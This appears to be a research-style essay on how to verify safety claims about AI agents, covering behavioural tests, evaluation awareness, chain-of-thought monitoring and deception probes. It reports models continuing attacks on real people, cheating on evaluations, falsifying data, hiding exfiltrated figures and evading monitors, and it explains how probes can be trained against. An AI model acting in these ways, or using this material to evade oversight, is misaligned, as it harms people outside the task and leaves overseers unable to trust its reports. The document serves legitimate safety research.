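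With each edited summary, the researchers then let the agent continue its task and separately asked the model about the situation. When asked, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope once about four pieces of information had been added. But when it continued the task, it carried on with the attack in every run, even with all 16 pieces added. When the summary also contained a section stating DO NOT ATTACK, it continued the attack in 3 of 25 runs.

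Asking an agent what it would do is therefore a poor substitute for watching it. If the company with the coding agent asks the agent whether it would ever delete a customer database, a correct and sensible answer is weak evidence for claim 4, that serious harm is rare.

Järviniemi and colleagues also tested whether the behaviour was peculiar to one incident. They ran eight models through the 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges from *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026). A supply-chain attack inserts malicious code into software that the real target relies on. In the challenges, earlier attempts had failed and the internet seemed to be available by accident. When models stopped short of an attack, the researchers recorded the main reason the models wrote down.

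| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason written for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
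| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

By the 3/n rule, 500 runs without an attack would put an upper limit of 0.6% on GPT-5.5's attack rate. But the runs covered only 100 different scenarios, so the limit for new scenarios is closer to 3%. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because of practical obstacles, such as being unable to create an account, so it might attack more often where attacking is easier. Opus 5.5, which also had no attacks, mostly wrote that an attack would be out of scope or harmful, which is more reassuring about its future behaviour if the written reason is the real one.

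### The score depends on the scoring rule

Evaluators can agree on what an agent did and still score it very differently. In June 2026, METR (2026), an independent tester of AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR estimates it from over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

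METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies, instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The result depended on how METR counted such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
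|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

Counting cheating as failure measures what the model achieves within the rules, which matters to a customer buying a coding agent. Counting it as success comes closer to measuring what the model could achieve if nobody enforced the rules, which matters more for estimating the damage it could do. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a capable model. METR does not consider any of the three numbers robust. It relied on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models.

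Claim 3, that the coding agent completes a stated share of tasks, therefore has to specify what counts as completing a task. Anyone checking the claim also needs a way to detect forbidden shortcuts, because tasks completed that way would otherwise be counted as successes.

Scores for tendencies are at least as sensitive. Three sources give different rates for GPT-6 Astra in AISI's supply-chain test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives 60 runs out of 499, or 12%. Souly and colleagues' later report on the test gives 29%, and Järviniemi and colleagues give 32%. The rates probably come from different versions of the test, because AISI made the simulation more realistic after early runs and later reduced the repetitions of each scenario from five to three. Under a rule or contract that set a limit of 20%, the same model would pass or fail depending on the version used.

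The wording of the task made an even larger difference. AISI took the ten scenarios most likely to produce an attack and ran them with one line added to the instructions: "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." Runs with an attack on an outsider fell from 26 out of 50 to 4 out of 49.

Whether an action is unsanctioned is also not always obvious. In those ten scenarios, GPT-6 Astra asked permission for a specific action in 82% of runs. The same automatic reply always told it to proceed using its best judgement, and it treated this as permission in 44% of runs. AISI still counts the attacks that followed as unsanctioned, which seems right because the reply didn't address the request and the model sometimes described the message as automated in its chain of thought. But a stricter evaluator might blame the test software for sending a reply that a person could misread.

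Automated graders also make mistakes. In AISI's sabotage study, the grader flagged a small share of runs as sabotage. People reviewed a sample of the flagged runs and found that every one in the sample was a false alarm, mostly because the model had given reasonable grounds for doing something less than ideal.

### How well models recognise tests

The impossibility argument about models that behave well only when tested depends on the model having a cue that it is being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), by Needham, Edkins and colleagues, measured how well models pick up such cues by asking them to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Answers were scored by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen test transcript above a randomly chosen real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Gemini 2.5 Pro, then a leading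 model, scored 0.83, and the human comparison group scored 0.92.

AISI's case study separates two sources of evaluation awareness. A model may recognise a test because the environment is unconvincing, for example when a tool returns an obviously invented result. It may also recognise the test from the task, since few real users ask a model to weaken its tendency to preserve itself. To study the environment alone, the researchers took real Claude Code sessions by AISI staff, reproduced the tasks in simulation, and asked models to identify the simulated session in each pair. Most models did worse than chance, and the best was right only 62% of the time.

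The sabotage scenarios were much easier to recognise as tests, even in the same simulated environment, and models often cited the high stakes when explaining their answers. Better simulation may not fix this, because a test of whether an agent would sabotage safety research has to give it the chance to do so, and ordinary users seldom do. But an agent that met such a task in real use might also suspect a test. If it did so equally often, the test would still represent its real behaviour fairly well.

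Researchers also count how often models mention, without being asked, that they may be in a test. Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36.3% of AISI's runs with reasoning switched on, and the Opus 4.5 preview in 17.1%. AISI recorded no mentions by GPT-5, mostly because it could not read that model's chain of thought.

More recent models often mention being tested. Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, had three days to test GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI. Astra's chain of thought expressed awareness of being evaluated in 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning setting and 41.1% at another setting, where the figure for GPT-5.5 was 27.7%. Apollo also found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of one simulated research task, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But Apollo concluded that, given the short testing period and the higher evaluation awareness, low rates of misbehaviour were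 not substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

The same problem affects Opus 5.5's result of zero in AISI's supply-chain test. Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs that it might be in an alignment test, but it identified that purpose 45% of the time when researchers asked afterwards. Later Anthropic models did so far more often and attacked far less. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently attribute the lower attack rates to better alignment.

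A model may also conclude that its surroundings are simulated without suspecting a test of its conduct. This can bias the result in the opposite direction, because the model may attack more freely against targets it treats as imaginary. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote in its chain of thought that its tool results were fabricated, so its attack rate of 32% might be higher than its rate against real targets. But Mythos 5 also described its targets as simulated during the July incident, when they were real people. A model's statement that its surroundings are simulated is therefore not a good reason to disregard what it does.

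### How much a clean result is worth

Evaluation awareness doesn't make clean results worthless, and a small extension of the earlier probability calculation shows why. Suppose a flawed agent misbehaves with probability q in any test it fails to recognise, but always behaves well in a test it recognises, which happens with probability r. The chance that it gets through n tests without misbehaving is

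(1 − q(1 − r))^n

With q at 10% and 100 tests, this gives:

| Share of tests the agent recognises | Chance of a clean record |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.003% |
| 50% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% |

A clean record is still strong evidence against a flaw of this size if the agent recognises half the tests, but almost no evidence if it recognises nearly all of them. The rates at which models mention tests look closer to the middle row than the last, but they probably understate r, since a model can respond to a cue without writing about it. OpenAI warns that reasoning about grading and oversight may not stay visible in the chain of thought.

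The calculation also assumes that recognition varies at random from one test to the next, but AISI's results suggest that it depends heavily on the task. An agent might recognise as a test every scenario that offers a chance to sabotage safety research, and almost none of the routine ones. In that case, more routine tests would add nothing to what is known about sabotage, and more sabotage tests would add very little.

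Evaluators can respond by building tests from real use. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. It kept each conversation unchanged up to the last turn, then had GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each produce that turn with simulated tools. An automated monitor looked for behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. It flagged 34 cases for Astra and 73 for Sol. It flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for credentials, but less often for most other kinds of behaviour.

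The simulation was fairly convincing. Another model, asked to pick the real version from each pair, chose Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. Astra's chain of thought still showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of runs, compared with 0.76% for the original traffic. When OpenAI excluded every case in which either model mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags, so awareness that the models wrote down does not explain the improvement.

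This is better evidence about a coding agent than an invented scenario. It also gives an idea of how demanding claim 4 is. Astra's 34 flags amount to about 63 per 100,000 tasks, and claim 4 allows fewer than one. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the monitor's definition of a serious case is broader than "serious harm". OpenAI treats the results mainly as a guide to risk inside the company, because outside customers use the model differently.

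GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly. METR found this somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI's methods would also have caught more dangerous tendencies. METR could become more concerned if future models show far fewer faults, because those models may have learned to avoid detection. I think this reasoning is sound but incomplete, since taken alone it could imply that no test result is ever good news. A fall in detected faults is good news to the extent that someone has separately shown that the detection still works. METR says that showing this requires deep access to the developer's internal systems, which a traditional test before release doesn't provide. Researchers have also tried to suppress evaluation awareness directly by altering a model's activations during the test.

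### Faithful reasoning and useful reasoning

The chain of thought can provide some of the missing evidence, but different uses of it require different properties. A chain of thought is faithful if it gives the considerations that produced the answer or action. It is monitorable if someone reading it can tell what the model is doing, and especially whether it is misbehaving. Claim 5, that the agent acted for the reasons it states, requires faithfulness, while detecting misbehaviour requires only monitorability.

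Suppose the coding agent can't make a test pass and writes, "I'll delete the failing test." A monitor can flag that sentence even if it doesn't fully explain why the agent deleted the test. But a faithful chain of thought may be of little use to a monitor if it is only three words long.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' chains of thought were faithful. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular option. If a model changed its answer to match the hint, the hint had probably influenced it, and a faithful chain of thought would have mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

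The researchers know part of the true cause because they planted it, so they can detect unfaithful reasoning without understanding the model's internals. They cannot confirm that reasoning is faithful, however, since a model that mentions the hint may still leave out other causes that nobody planted. The models tested are also old, and the experiment covers a case in which a model hardly needs to reason, because it can copy a hint without writing anything down.

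*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, argues that today's models must use written text as working memory for sufficiently difficult tasks, so a monitor can see at least some of the reasoning that a complicated harmful plan would require. On easier tasks, models write down their reasoning only because training has inclined them to. On this view, written reasoning can often be unfaithful on simple questions and still be useful for monitoring where the danger is greatest. Korbak and colleagues warn that changes in training or architecture could remove this opportunity, and they want developers to measure monitorability and publish the results.

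This argument doesn't address a problem seen in Mythos 5. Järviniemi and colleagues asked models whether the maintainer was real and identified 15 kinds of invalid argument in the answers. Every invalid argument supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file in the maintainer's project containing instructions for Claude, although such files are common in projects where people use Claude to write code. A preliminary analysis found similar arguments in the chain of thought.

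The researchers call this a form of motivated reasoning. They suspect that training that rewards completed tasks encouraged it, but they do not know enough about Anthropic's training to confirm this. The written reasoning might accurately record a bad inference, or it might justify a decision the model had already made. In either case, a monitor may have trouble because the text presents a harmful action as harmless. Depending on the model, only 11–57% of the runs in which the attack continued contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

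### The fall in monitorability in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI measures monitorability by having one model perform a task while another, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did. The monitor may see only the chain of thought, only the actions and outputs, or everything. The questions are of three types:

- Intervention: did a change the researchers made, such as adding a hint, affect the answer?
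- Process: which steps did the model take, on a problem that has only a few valid solutions?
- Outcome: does the result have some property that OpenAI can check independently, such as exploiting a flaw in the scoring?

The score, called g-mean², is the share of true cases that the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases that it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero because it clears none of the innocent cases. This is close to the standard for verification because it gives the monitor's error rates on cases where the truth is known, though only for these particular tasks.

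In tests of how well a monitor could work from the chain of thought alone, GPT-6 Astra scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol at most chain-of-thought lengths. Most of the gap arose because Astra wrote less, sometimes little or nothing. When OpenAI compared chains of thought of similar length, the gap narrowed for longer ones but did not disappear. For example, in one set of health questions, a planted opinion from the patient shifted Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gave a rationale that seemed independent of that opinion. On programming tasks that could not be solved honestly, Astra was more likely than Sol to describe a forbidden workaround as ordinary code cleanup.

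Monitors that saw only a model's actions did better with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol, partly because Astra was less skilled at hiding what it did. In one test, both models smuggled out the same confidential figures, but Astra hid them less well. A monitor that saw everything, as OpenAI's production monitor does, generally did worse with Astra than with Sol.

Astra can also do more without any written reasoning. OpenAI says that the set of tasks it can complete this way is much larger than for earlier models, and it cites AISI evaluations suggesting that the length of such tasks may have grown about tenfold. This weakens the argument from necessity in Korbak and colleagues' paper, since fewer tasks now force the model to write its reasoning down. (OpenAI does not currently plan to offer customers a setting without reasoning.)

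The fall also complicates OpenAI's evidence that Astra behaves better. In the simulation based on Codex tasks, OpenAI identified misalignment by judging the chain of thought. If Astra's chain of thought contains less incriminating material, a monitor will flag fewer cases even if behaviour has not changed. The drop from 73 flags to 34 may therefore overstate the improvement. I doubt that this effect accounts for the whole drop, because Astra also improved in tests that scored its actions directly. In one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around a denied command in 5% of runs, and Astra never did.

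### Why chain-of-thought monitoring is still worth keeping

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes preserving monitorability as a core goal of the company's research, but acknowledges that auditors need techniques that go beyond the chain of thought. The chain of thought is unfaithful on simple questions and is getting worse as evidence, so one might ask why anyone should defend it.

The main reason to monitor an agent's written reasoning is that it still adds information. In OpenAI's tests, monitors that could read the chain of thought performed substantially better than those that saw only actions. The difference matters most for subtle misbehaviour. If an agent does poor work on a safety task, its actions alone may not reveal whether it failed on purpose or made a mistake. Highly destructive actions are often incriminating even without written reasoning.

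Investigators rely on the chain of thought too. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that they have no clear way to verify what a model writes about itself, but they say that reading the chain of thought was crucial to understanding the July incident. The comparison of the two zeros in the supply-chain test, for example, would have been impossible without the chain of thought.

A chain of thought that sets out a plan to deceive a maintainer, followed by the deception, is strong evidence of a problem, even if the text is incomplete. A harmless chain of thought is weak evidence that there is no problem, and that evidence became weaker with GPT-6 Astra. It therefore makes sense to use the chain of thought to find problems, but not to accept a harmless one as proof of claim 6, that the agent has no hidden objective.

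To keep chains of thought useful for monitoring, developers have to avoid training models to produce ones that merely look good, since this would pressure the models to conceal problems. METR credits OpenAI with holding back from such training, and OpenAI is fairly confident that no significant direct pressure of this kind affected Astra. Monitorability fell anyway, so restraint in training is not enough to preserve it. OpenAI says it will not accept further decline beyond a limit unless it has new ways to show that alignment carries over to new situations, but it does not quantify that limit in its system card.

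Outsiders can use this evidence only if the developer gives them the full text. Apollo could compare Astra's evaluation awareness only with GPT-5.5's, because it had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's chain of thought.

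## What measurements of internal activity show

GPT-6 Astra can do many tasks with little or no written reasoning, but like every language model, it must compute numbers called activations to produce output. Someone with white-box access can record them at every step. Interpreting them is harder, because a large model computes thousands of them at each layer for every token (a word or part of a word).

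### How a probe reads a property

The simplest method is a linear probe. At a chosen layer, the activations for one token form a list of numbers, h. The probe multiplies each number by its own weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

score = w·h + b

To build a probe for deception, researchers collect responses labelled honest or deceptive, run the model on each one and record h. They fit w and b so that deceptive responses score higher than honest ones, and choose a threshold above which the probe flags a response. They then test the probe on responses they held back. In Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, h has 5,376 numbers, so the probe needs almost no computation compared with the model itself.

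If the probe works on the held-back responses, the activations contain information that separates the two groups and that may not be visible in the outputs alone. Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment in which probes on reasoning models picked up a signal associated with refusing a request. The signal dropped sharply partway through the reasoning, before the answer began, and the answer alone would not have revealed this.

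But the probe's result is only a correlation, and may reflect some other difference between the groups. If every deceptive example comes from a prompt that tells the model to lie, a probe that detects that instruction will classify every example correctly without detecting any lies.

Even if a probe reads the intended property, the model may not act on it. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) cites a clinical study in which Basu and colleagues found a 53-percentage-point gap between detecting hazards in a model's internal representations and the model's output behaviour. A hospital therefore could not treat a successful probe as evidence that the model would warn anyone of a hazard.

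### How interventions test for causes

To find out whether a model uses some piece of information, researchers change the information and see whether the output changes. Activation patching does this with a pair of similar prompts:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and save its activations.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in the city of", which should produce "Rome".
3. Run the Colosseum prompt again, but at one layer and one position overwrite the activations with those saved from the Eiffel Tower prompt.
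4. Check whether the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris".

If swapping the activations at one point in a model changes its answer, the activations at that point affect the answer to that prompt. Researchers can repeat the swap at other points to map where the information travels. A swap that changes nothing is harder to interpret, because another pathway may carry the same information. The swap may also create a combination of activations that never occurs in normal use.

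In steering, a related method, researchers add a multiple of some direction, such as a probe's w, to the activations while the model runs. If adding a "deception" direction makes the model lie more often and subtracting it makes the model lie less often, the direction has a causal effect on lying. A large enough change in any direction can disrupt a model, so researchers should also test random changes of the same size for comparison.

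### Methods that don't start from a label

Probes and patching require researchers to know what they are looking for. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to find out what a model represents without deciding in advance. Networks seem to represent many more features than they have neurons, by letting the features overlap, which would explain why one neuron responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that tries to undo the overlap:

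f = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂f + b₂

A sparse autoencoder expands the activations h into a much longer list of features f, then uses f to build a reconstruction ĥ. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises feature activity, so that only a few features are active at a time. Researchers, or another language model, then read the passages that activate a feature most strongly and give the feature a label, such as "insecure code". These labels are hypotheses about what the model represents, and some will be wrong. The reconstruction also always loses some of the original activity.

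Circuit tracing connects such features into an account of how the model produced one output. Researchers replace parts of the model with a substitute built from sparse features, calculate how much each active feature contributed to later ones, and keep the strongest links. They then test the account by changing features in the original model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku named the capital of the state containing Dallas. The trace included features for Texas, and replacing these with features for California changed the answer from Austin to Sacramento, which is strong causal evidence about that one prompt. The researchers said the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

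Other tools translate activations into sentences. An activation oracle, for example, is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. Anyone can read its answers, but like other text from language models, they can be fluent and wrong. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) say that sparse autoencoder features and activation oracles could in principle establish what a model believes, but that sufficiently reliable and general evidence is hard to obtain.

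### The deception probes of early 2025

The best-known evidence that internal measurements can detect lying comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained probes on Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B. For one probe, they placed the same factual statements after instructions to be honest and after instructions to be deceptive, so the probe could learn only from the effect of the instruction. They trained another on short role-play scenarios in which a character had a reason either to lie or to tell the truth.

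On more realistic deception, such as concealing insider trading, the probes achieved AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999. With the threshold set for 1% false positives, they caught 95–99% of deceptive responses.

The 1% false alarm rate is for responses in Alpaca, a collection of ordinary requests and answers unrelated to deception. In real use, the responses most likely to cause false alarms are honest ones given under pressure, such as a truthful denial of insider trading. Their false alarm rate could be much higher than that of recipes and summaries.

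Recall, the share of deceptive responses caught, also depended on how the researchers set the threshold. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce the reported performance only by copying an apparent discrepancy between the published code and the described method. The described method averages the token scores within each response and sets the threshold so that 1% of Alpaca responses have averages above it. The code instead pooled the token scores from all responses, which gave long responses more weight. After correction, recall on the role-play test fell from 96% to 73.2%.

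### What the probes had learned

Later researchers asked whether such probes detect lies or something that usually accompanies them. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, instructed four Gemma 3 models to answer factual questions falsely and trained probes to detect the resulting responses. The probes were almost perfect, with AUROCs of at least 0.998. But 29–41% of the "deceptive" responses may not have been deceptive, because the model had given the correct answer despite the instruction. For the largest model, the AUROC was 1.000 on real lies and 0.998 on these correct answers. The probe had apparently learned to detect that the model had been instructed to deceive.

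von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for specific confusions in eight earlier probes, including three from the early-2025 study. In their compliance test, the model had to give the answer to a sum in square brackets. The correct answer came in round brackets, which broke the instruction, and the wrong answer came in square ones. A probe that tracks truth should favour the correct answer anyway.

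In another test, the model played characters such as a flat-earther. Under their own prompts, the character gave false answers and the ordinary assistant gave true ones, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. The researchers therefore also placed both answers after the same character prompt. These are some of the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B:

| Probe | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Compliance test |
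|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, contrasting instructions | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, role-play | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| Cooney and colleagues, "did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| von Klinski and colleagues, new probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

An AUROC of 0.17 is much worse than guessing. It means the probe usually rated the obedient wrong answer as more truthful than the disobedient correct one.

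Von Klinski and colleagues count a model as lying when it plays a flat-earther on request, because the user receives false information whether or not the model is playing a character. This definition is reasonable for a monitor, but it is broader than the usual meaning of lying. That objection doesn't affect the compliance test, which involves no character.

### Whether better training data solves the problem

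More varied training data is a fairly simple remedy for some of these failures. In Kumar's experiments, the largest model's probe did no better than chance when the model was asked to answer in styles such as that of a pirate or a poet. After Kumar added four of the eight styles to the training data, the average AUROC on the other four was 0.983. The new probe in the table did well because its training data included cases in which the model had been told to give the wrong answer, so the true answer was not always the obedient one. Its success on the test of whether probes confuse truth with obedience is therefore unsurprising, but it also performed best with the character prompts.

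More varied training data doesn't always help, though. When Cooney and colleagues tried a more varied training set for the early-2025 probe, the median result across models fell slightly. Researchers also have to know which confusion to remove. On a different model, Gemma 4 31B, the "did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all three of von Klinski and colleagues' tests for specific confusions, but only 0.17 when both answers followed the same character prompt, so something else was causing its errors.

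Probes face a harder test on models that have learned through training to lie. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 such models, based on two versions of the open model Qwen. One kind treated every user as female. It used feminine forms when translating a user's sentences into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked directly. The belief that the user was female appeared in its chain of thought, which gave the researchers evidence that the denial was a lie.

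The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies and the share of honest answers correctly identified. Guessing gives 0.5. The early-2025 probe fell from 0.85 on models told to lie to 0.52 on models trained to lie. Its AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so it still tended to score lies above honest answers, but the threshold set on ordinary chat no longer separated them. The "did you lie?" probe, which uses the model's activations at its reply to that question, fell from 0.81 to 0.65. A language model reading the chain of thought scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected cases in which the chain of thought revealed the lie.

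Across 31 open models told to lie, every detector tended to work better on more capable models. Nobody has shown that this also holds for models trained to lie.

### How rare lies overwhelm a good detector

Suppose a detector had 99% recall and a 1% false positive rate in deployment. If 100 of a million responses are deceptive, it catches 99 of them. It also raises a false alarm on 1% of the other 999,900, or 9,999 responses. That makes about 10,100 alarms, of which 99 are correct.

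The same detector is far more useful when deception is common. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, put nine models under pressure in simulated office tasks. Their automated judge found misleading reports in 24.8% of the runs it could classify for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 1.7% for GPT-6 Astra. Applying those rates to a million responses shows how much the answer depends on them:

| Share of responses that are deceptive | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
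|---|---|---|---|
| 24.8% | 245,520 | 7,520 | 97% |
| 1.7% | 16,830 | 9,830 | 63% |
| 0.01% | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |

A company could still use the detector in the last case to narrow a million responses to about 10,000 for closer review, missing only one lie. That might be worthwhile if a second check were cheap and accurate. The false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 10,000 for half the alarms to be right. Showing that a detector has a rate this low would take about 30,000 representative honest responses with no false alarms, by the 3/n rule.

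The number of alarms is almost no help in verifying that a model never lies. An entirely honest model would set off about 10,000 alarms in a million responses, typically varying by about 100 through chance. The 100 lies add only 99 correct alarms, so even an auditor who knew the exact false-positive rate would have trouble telling the two models apart without investigating the alarms.

### Probes on long agent runs

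False alarms are harder to control with agents because each run gives the detector many chances to raise one. Runs in Zhang and colleagues' tests averaged 16 turns. In one task, an agent had to forward a return label by email, but the attachment was unreadable. The agent wrote a text file under the original filename, sent that, and reported that it had sent the printable label. The judge labelled such runs by comparing the agent's report with the record of what it had done.

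The researchers then tested probes on runs by Gemini models. For outright false claims, the AUROC was 0.979, as impressive as the early-2025 results. Recall was much lower when they required few false alarms:

| False positives per ordinary turn | Deceptive runs caught (of 37) | Honest 16-turn runs with at least one false alarm, if turns are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19% | 15% |
| 2% | 57% | 28% |
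| 5% | 100% | 56% |

The last column is calculated as 1 − (1 − false-positive rate)^16, which assumes that turns are independent, though real turns are unlikely to be. A coding agent may take 100 turns, and on the same assumption even the 1% setting would raise a false alarm in 63% of honest runs.

Zhang and colleagues fed the finished transcripts through GLM-4.7-Flash, a smaller open model, and trained the probes on its activations rather than Gemini's. An outsider could do this with only the transcripts, which helps when a developer refuses white-box access. However, it measures how one model processes another's text, so it cannot support claim 5 or claim 6, which are about the agent's own computation. Comparing the agent's report with a reliable log is also a more direct way to detect false reports about completed work.

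Other evidence on long runs is thin. Zhu and colleagues conclude that methods developed for static models have limits when applied to agents, whose decisions build on one another. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) note that many studies of language models' mechanisms examine only the prediction of a single next token. A probe may also stop fitting the model as a conversation continues. Von Klinski and colleagues cite work by Lampinen and colleagues showing that a model's representations of truth can change substantially during a conversation. A probe trained on short exchanges would need to be tested again late in a long run, after the agent has read documents and summarised its own history.

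### The dispute over sparse autoencoders

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team compared ways of detecting harmful intent in users' requests. Simple probes on a model's raw activations did better than probes built on sparse autoencoder features, including on kinds of data they had not seen in training. Autoencoders had once looked like a way around the need for labelled examples, and the team was testing whether probes built on their features would be less prone to confusion than probes fitted to raw activations. They should be, if autoencoders split activations into the concepts a model really uses.

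Seth and Sankarapu cite other studies in which sparse autoencoders performed worse than linear probes or even random baselines. Sparse autoencoders also did poorly at changing models' behaviour. Orgad and colleagues cite a benchmark, AxBench, in which ordinary prompting and fine-tuning often steered models better than interpretability methods did.

Google DeepMind's team responded by moving towards what it calls "pragmatic" interpretability. Researchers choose a practical problem and try the simplest method that might work, rather than trying to reverse-engineer a whole network. They judge the result by whether it solves the problem. Seth and Sankarapu seem too pessimistic in seeing this as part of a retreat from the kind of evidence that regulators need. The retreat is from one research programme, and a simple probe with a measured error rate would be more useful to an auditor than an elaborate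 explanation without one.

Defenders of sparse autoencoders can reply that these comparisons favour the probe because the researchers already knew what they wanted to detect and had labelled examples of it. An auditor checking claim 6 doesn't know what the hidden objective might be, so has no labelled examples to train a probe on. An autoencoder could still help by producing a feature that made the auditor suspicious, even if a probe would detect that feature more accurately afterwards. Seth and Sankarapu name Anthropic as the main counterexample to the retreat, citing its work on auditing models for hidden objectives. The fairest test of this reply is an auditing game, in which researchers plant a fault in a model and auditors try to find it.

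### Suppressing a model's recognition of tests

Internal measurements can also strengthen behavioural tests. A clean result says little if the model recognises nearly every test, so researchers have tried to interfere with the recognition itself:

1. Collect prompts that look like tests and similar prompts that look like real use.
2. Record the activations for both groups and subtract one average from the other, which gives a direction associated with being tested.
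3. Repeat the behavioural test while removing or reducing that direction in the model's activations.
4. Compare the results with those of an unaltered model, and of a model altered by a random direction of the same size.

Anthropic ran an experiment of this kind before it released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and found that misbehaviour increased in some tests. Such an increase is evidence that recognising the test had made the model behave better, provided that the random directions had a smaller effect. Without that comparison, misbehaviour might have increased only because changing the activations damaged the model.

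Unchanged behaviour is reassuring only to the extent that the suppression worked. In the earlier example of a flawed agent facing 100 tests, cutting the share of tests it recognises from 99% to 50% would reduce its chance of a clean record from 90% to 0.6%. The method could make a clean record far more informative, but someone has to measure how much recognition remains, using more than a count of how often the model mentions a test. The model may represent the same cue in several directions, and the researchers removed only one of them.

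### Why absence is harder to show

Researchers can show that a model represents a property by finding a single direction in its internal activity that predicts the property on new data. They can show that the property matters by finding one intervention that changes the model's behaviour. Showing that no such feature exists is harder, because they would have to rule out every form it could take.

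Deception seems to take many forms inside a model. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) repeatedly found a direction that separated deceptive arguments from honest ones, removed it from the activations and searched again. They found about 20 directions in a model with 3 billion weights and nearly 100 in models with 7 and 14 billion. Kumar reached a compatible result by limiting how many dimensions of the activations a probe could use. The AUROC was 0.61–0.80 with one dimension and 0.91–0.99 with five. Internal activity also differed between kinds of deception. For the largest Gemma model, a probe trained on false answers to factual questions scored only 0.15 on statements that contradicted the model's own beliefs. If an auditor finds no deception with one probe, that is therefore weak evidence that the model isn't deceptive.

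A model may also have been trained in a way that hides the signal a probe looks for. Kumar cites an experiment by Gupta and Jenner, who rewarded a model for continuing to deceive while keeping a probe's score low. The model kept deceiving, and the probe did no better than chance at detecting it. The experiment left open whether a new probe, trained on the altered model, could have recovered the signal. Until that is known, an auditor has good reason to withhold its probes from the people training the model.

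Detectors avoid the problem of rival explanations, but measuring their error rates requires models known to be lying. No one has a collection of highly capable models that developed hidden objectives on their own, so researchers build examples. Cooney and colleagues point out that this is circular, because proving that an example is lying requires some way of detecting the lie. The constructed examples may also be easier to detect than the cases that matter most.

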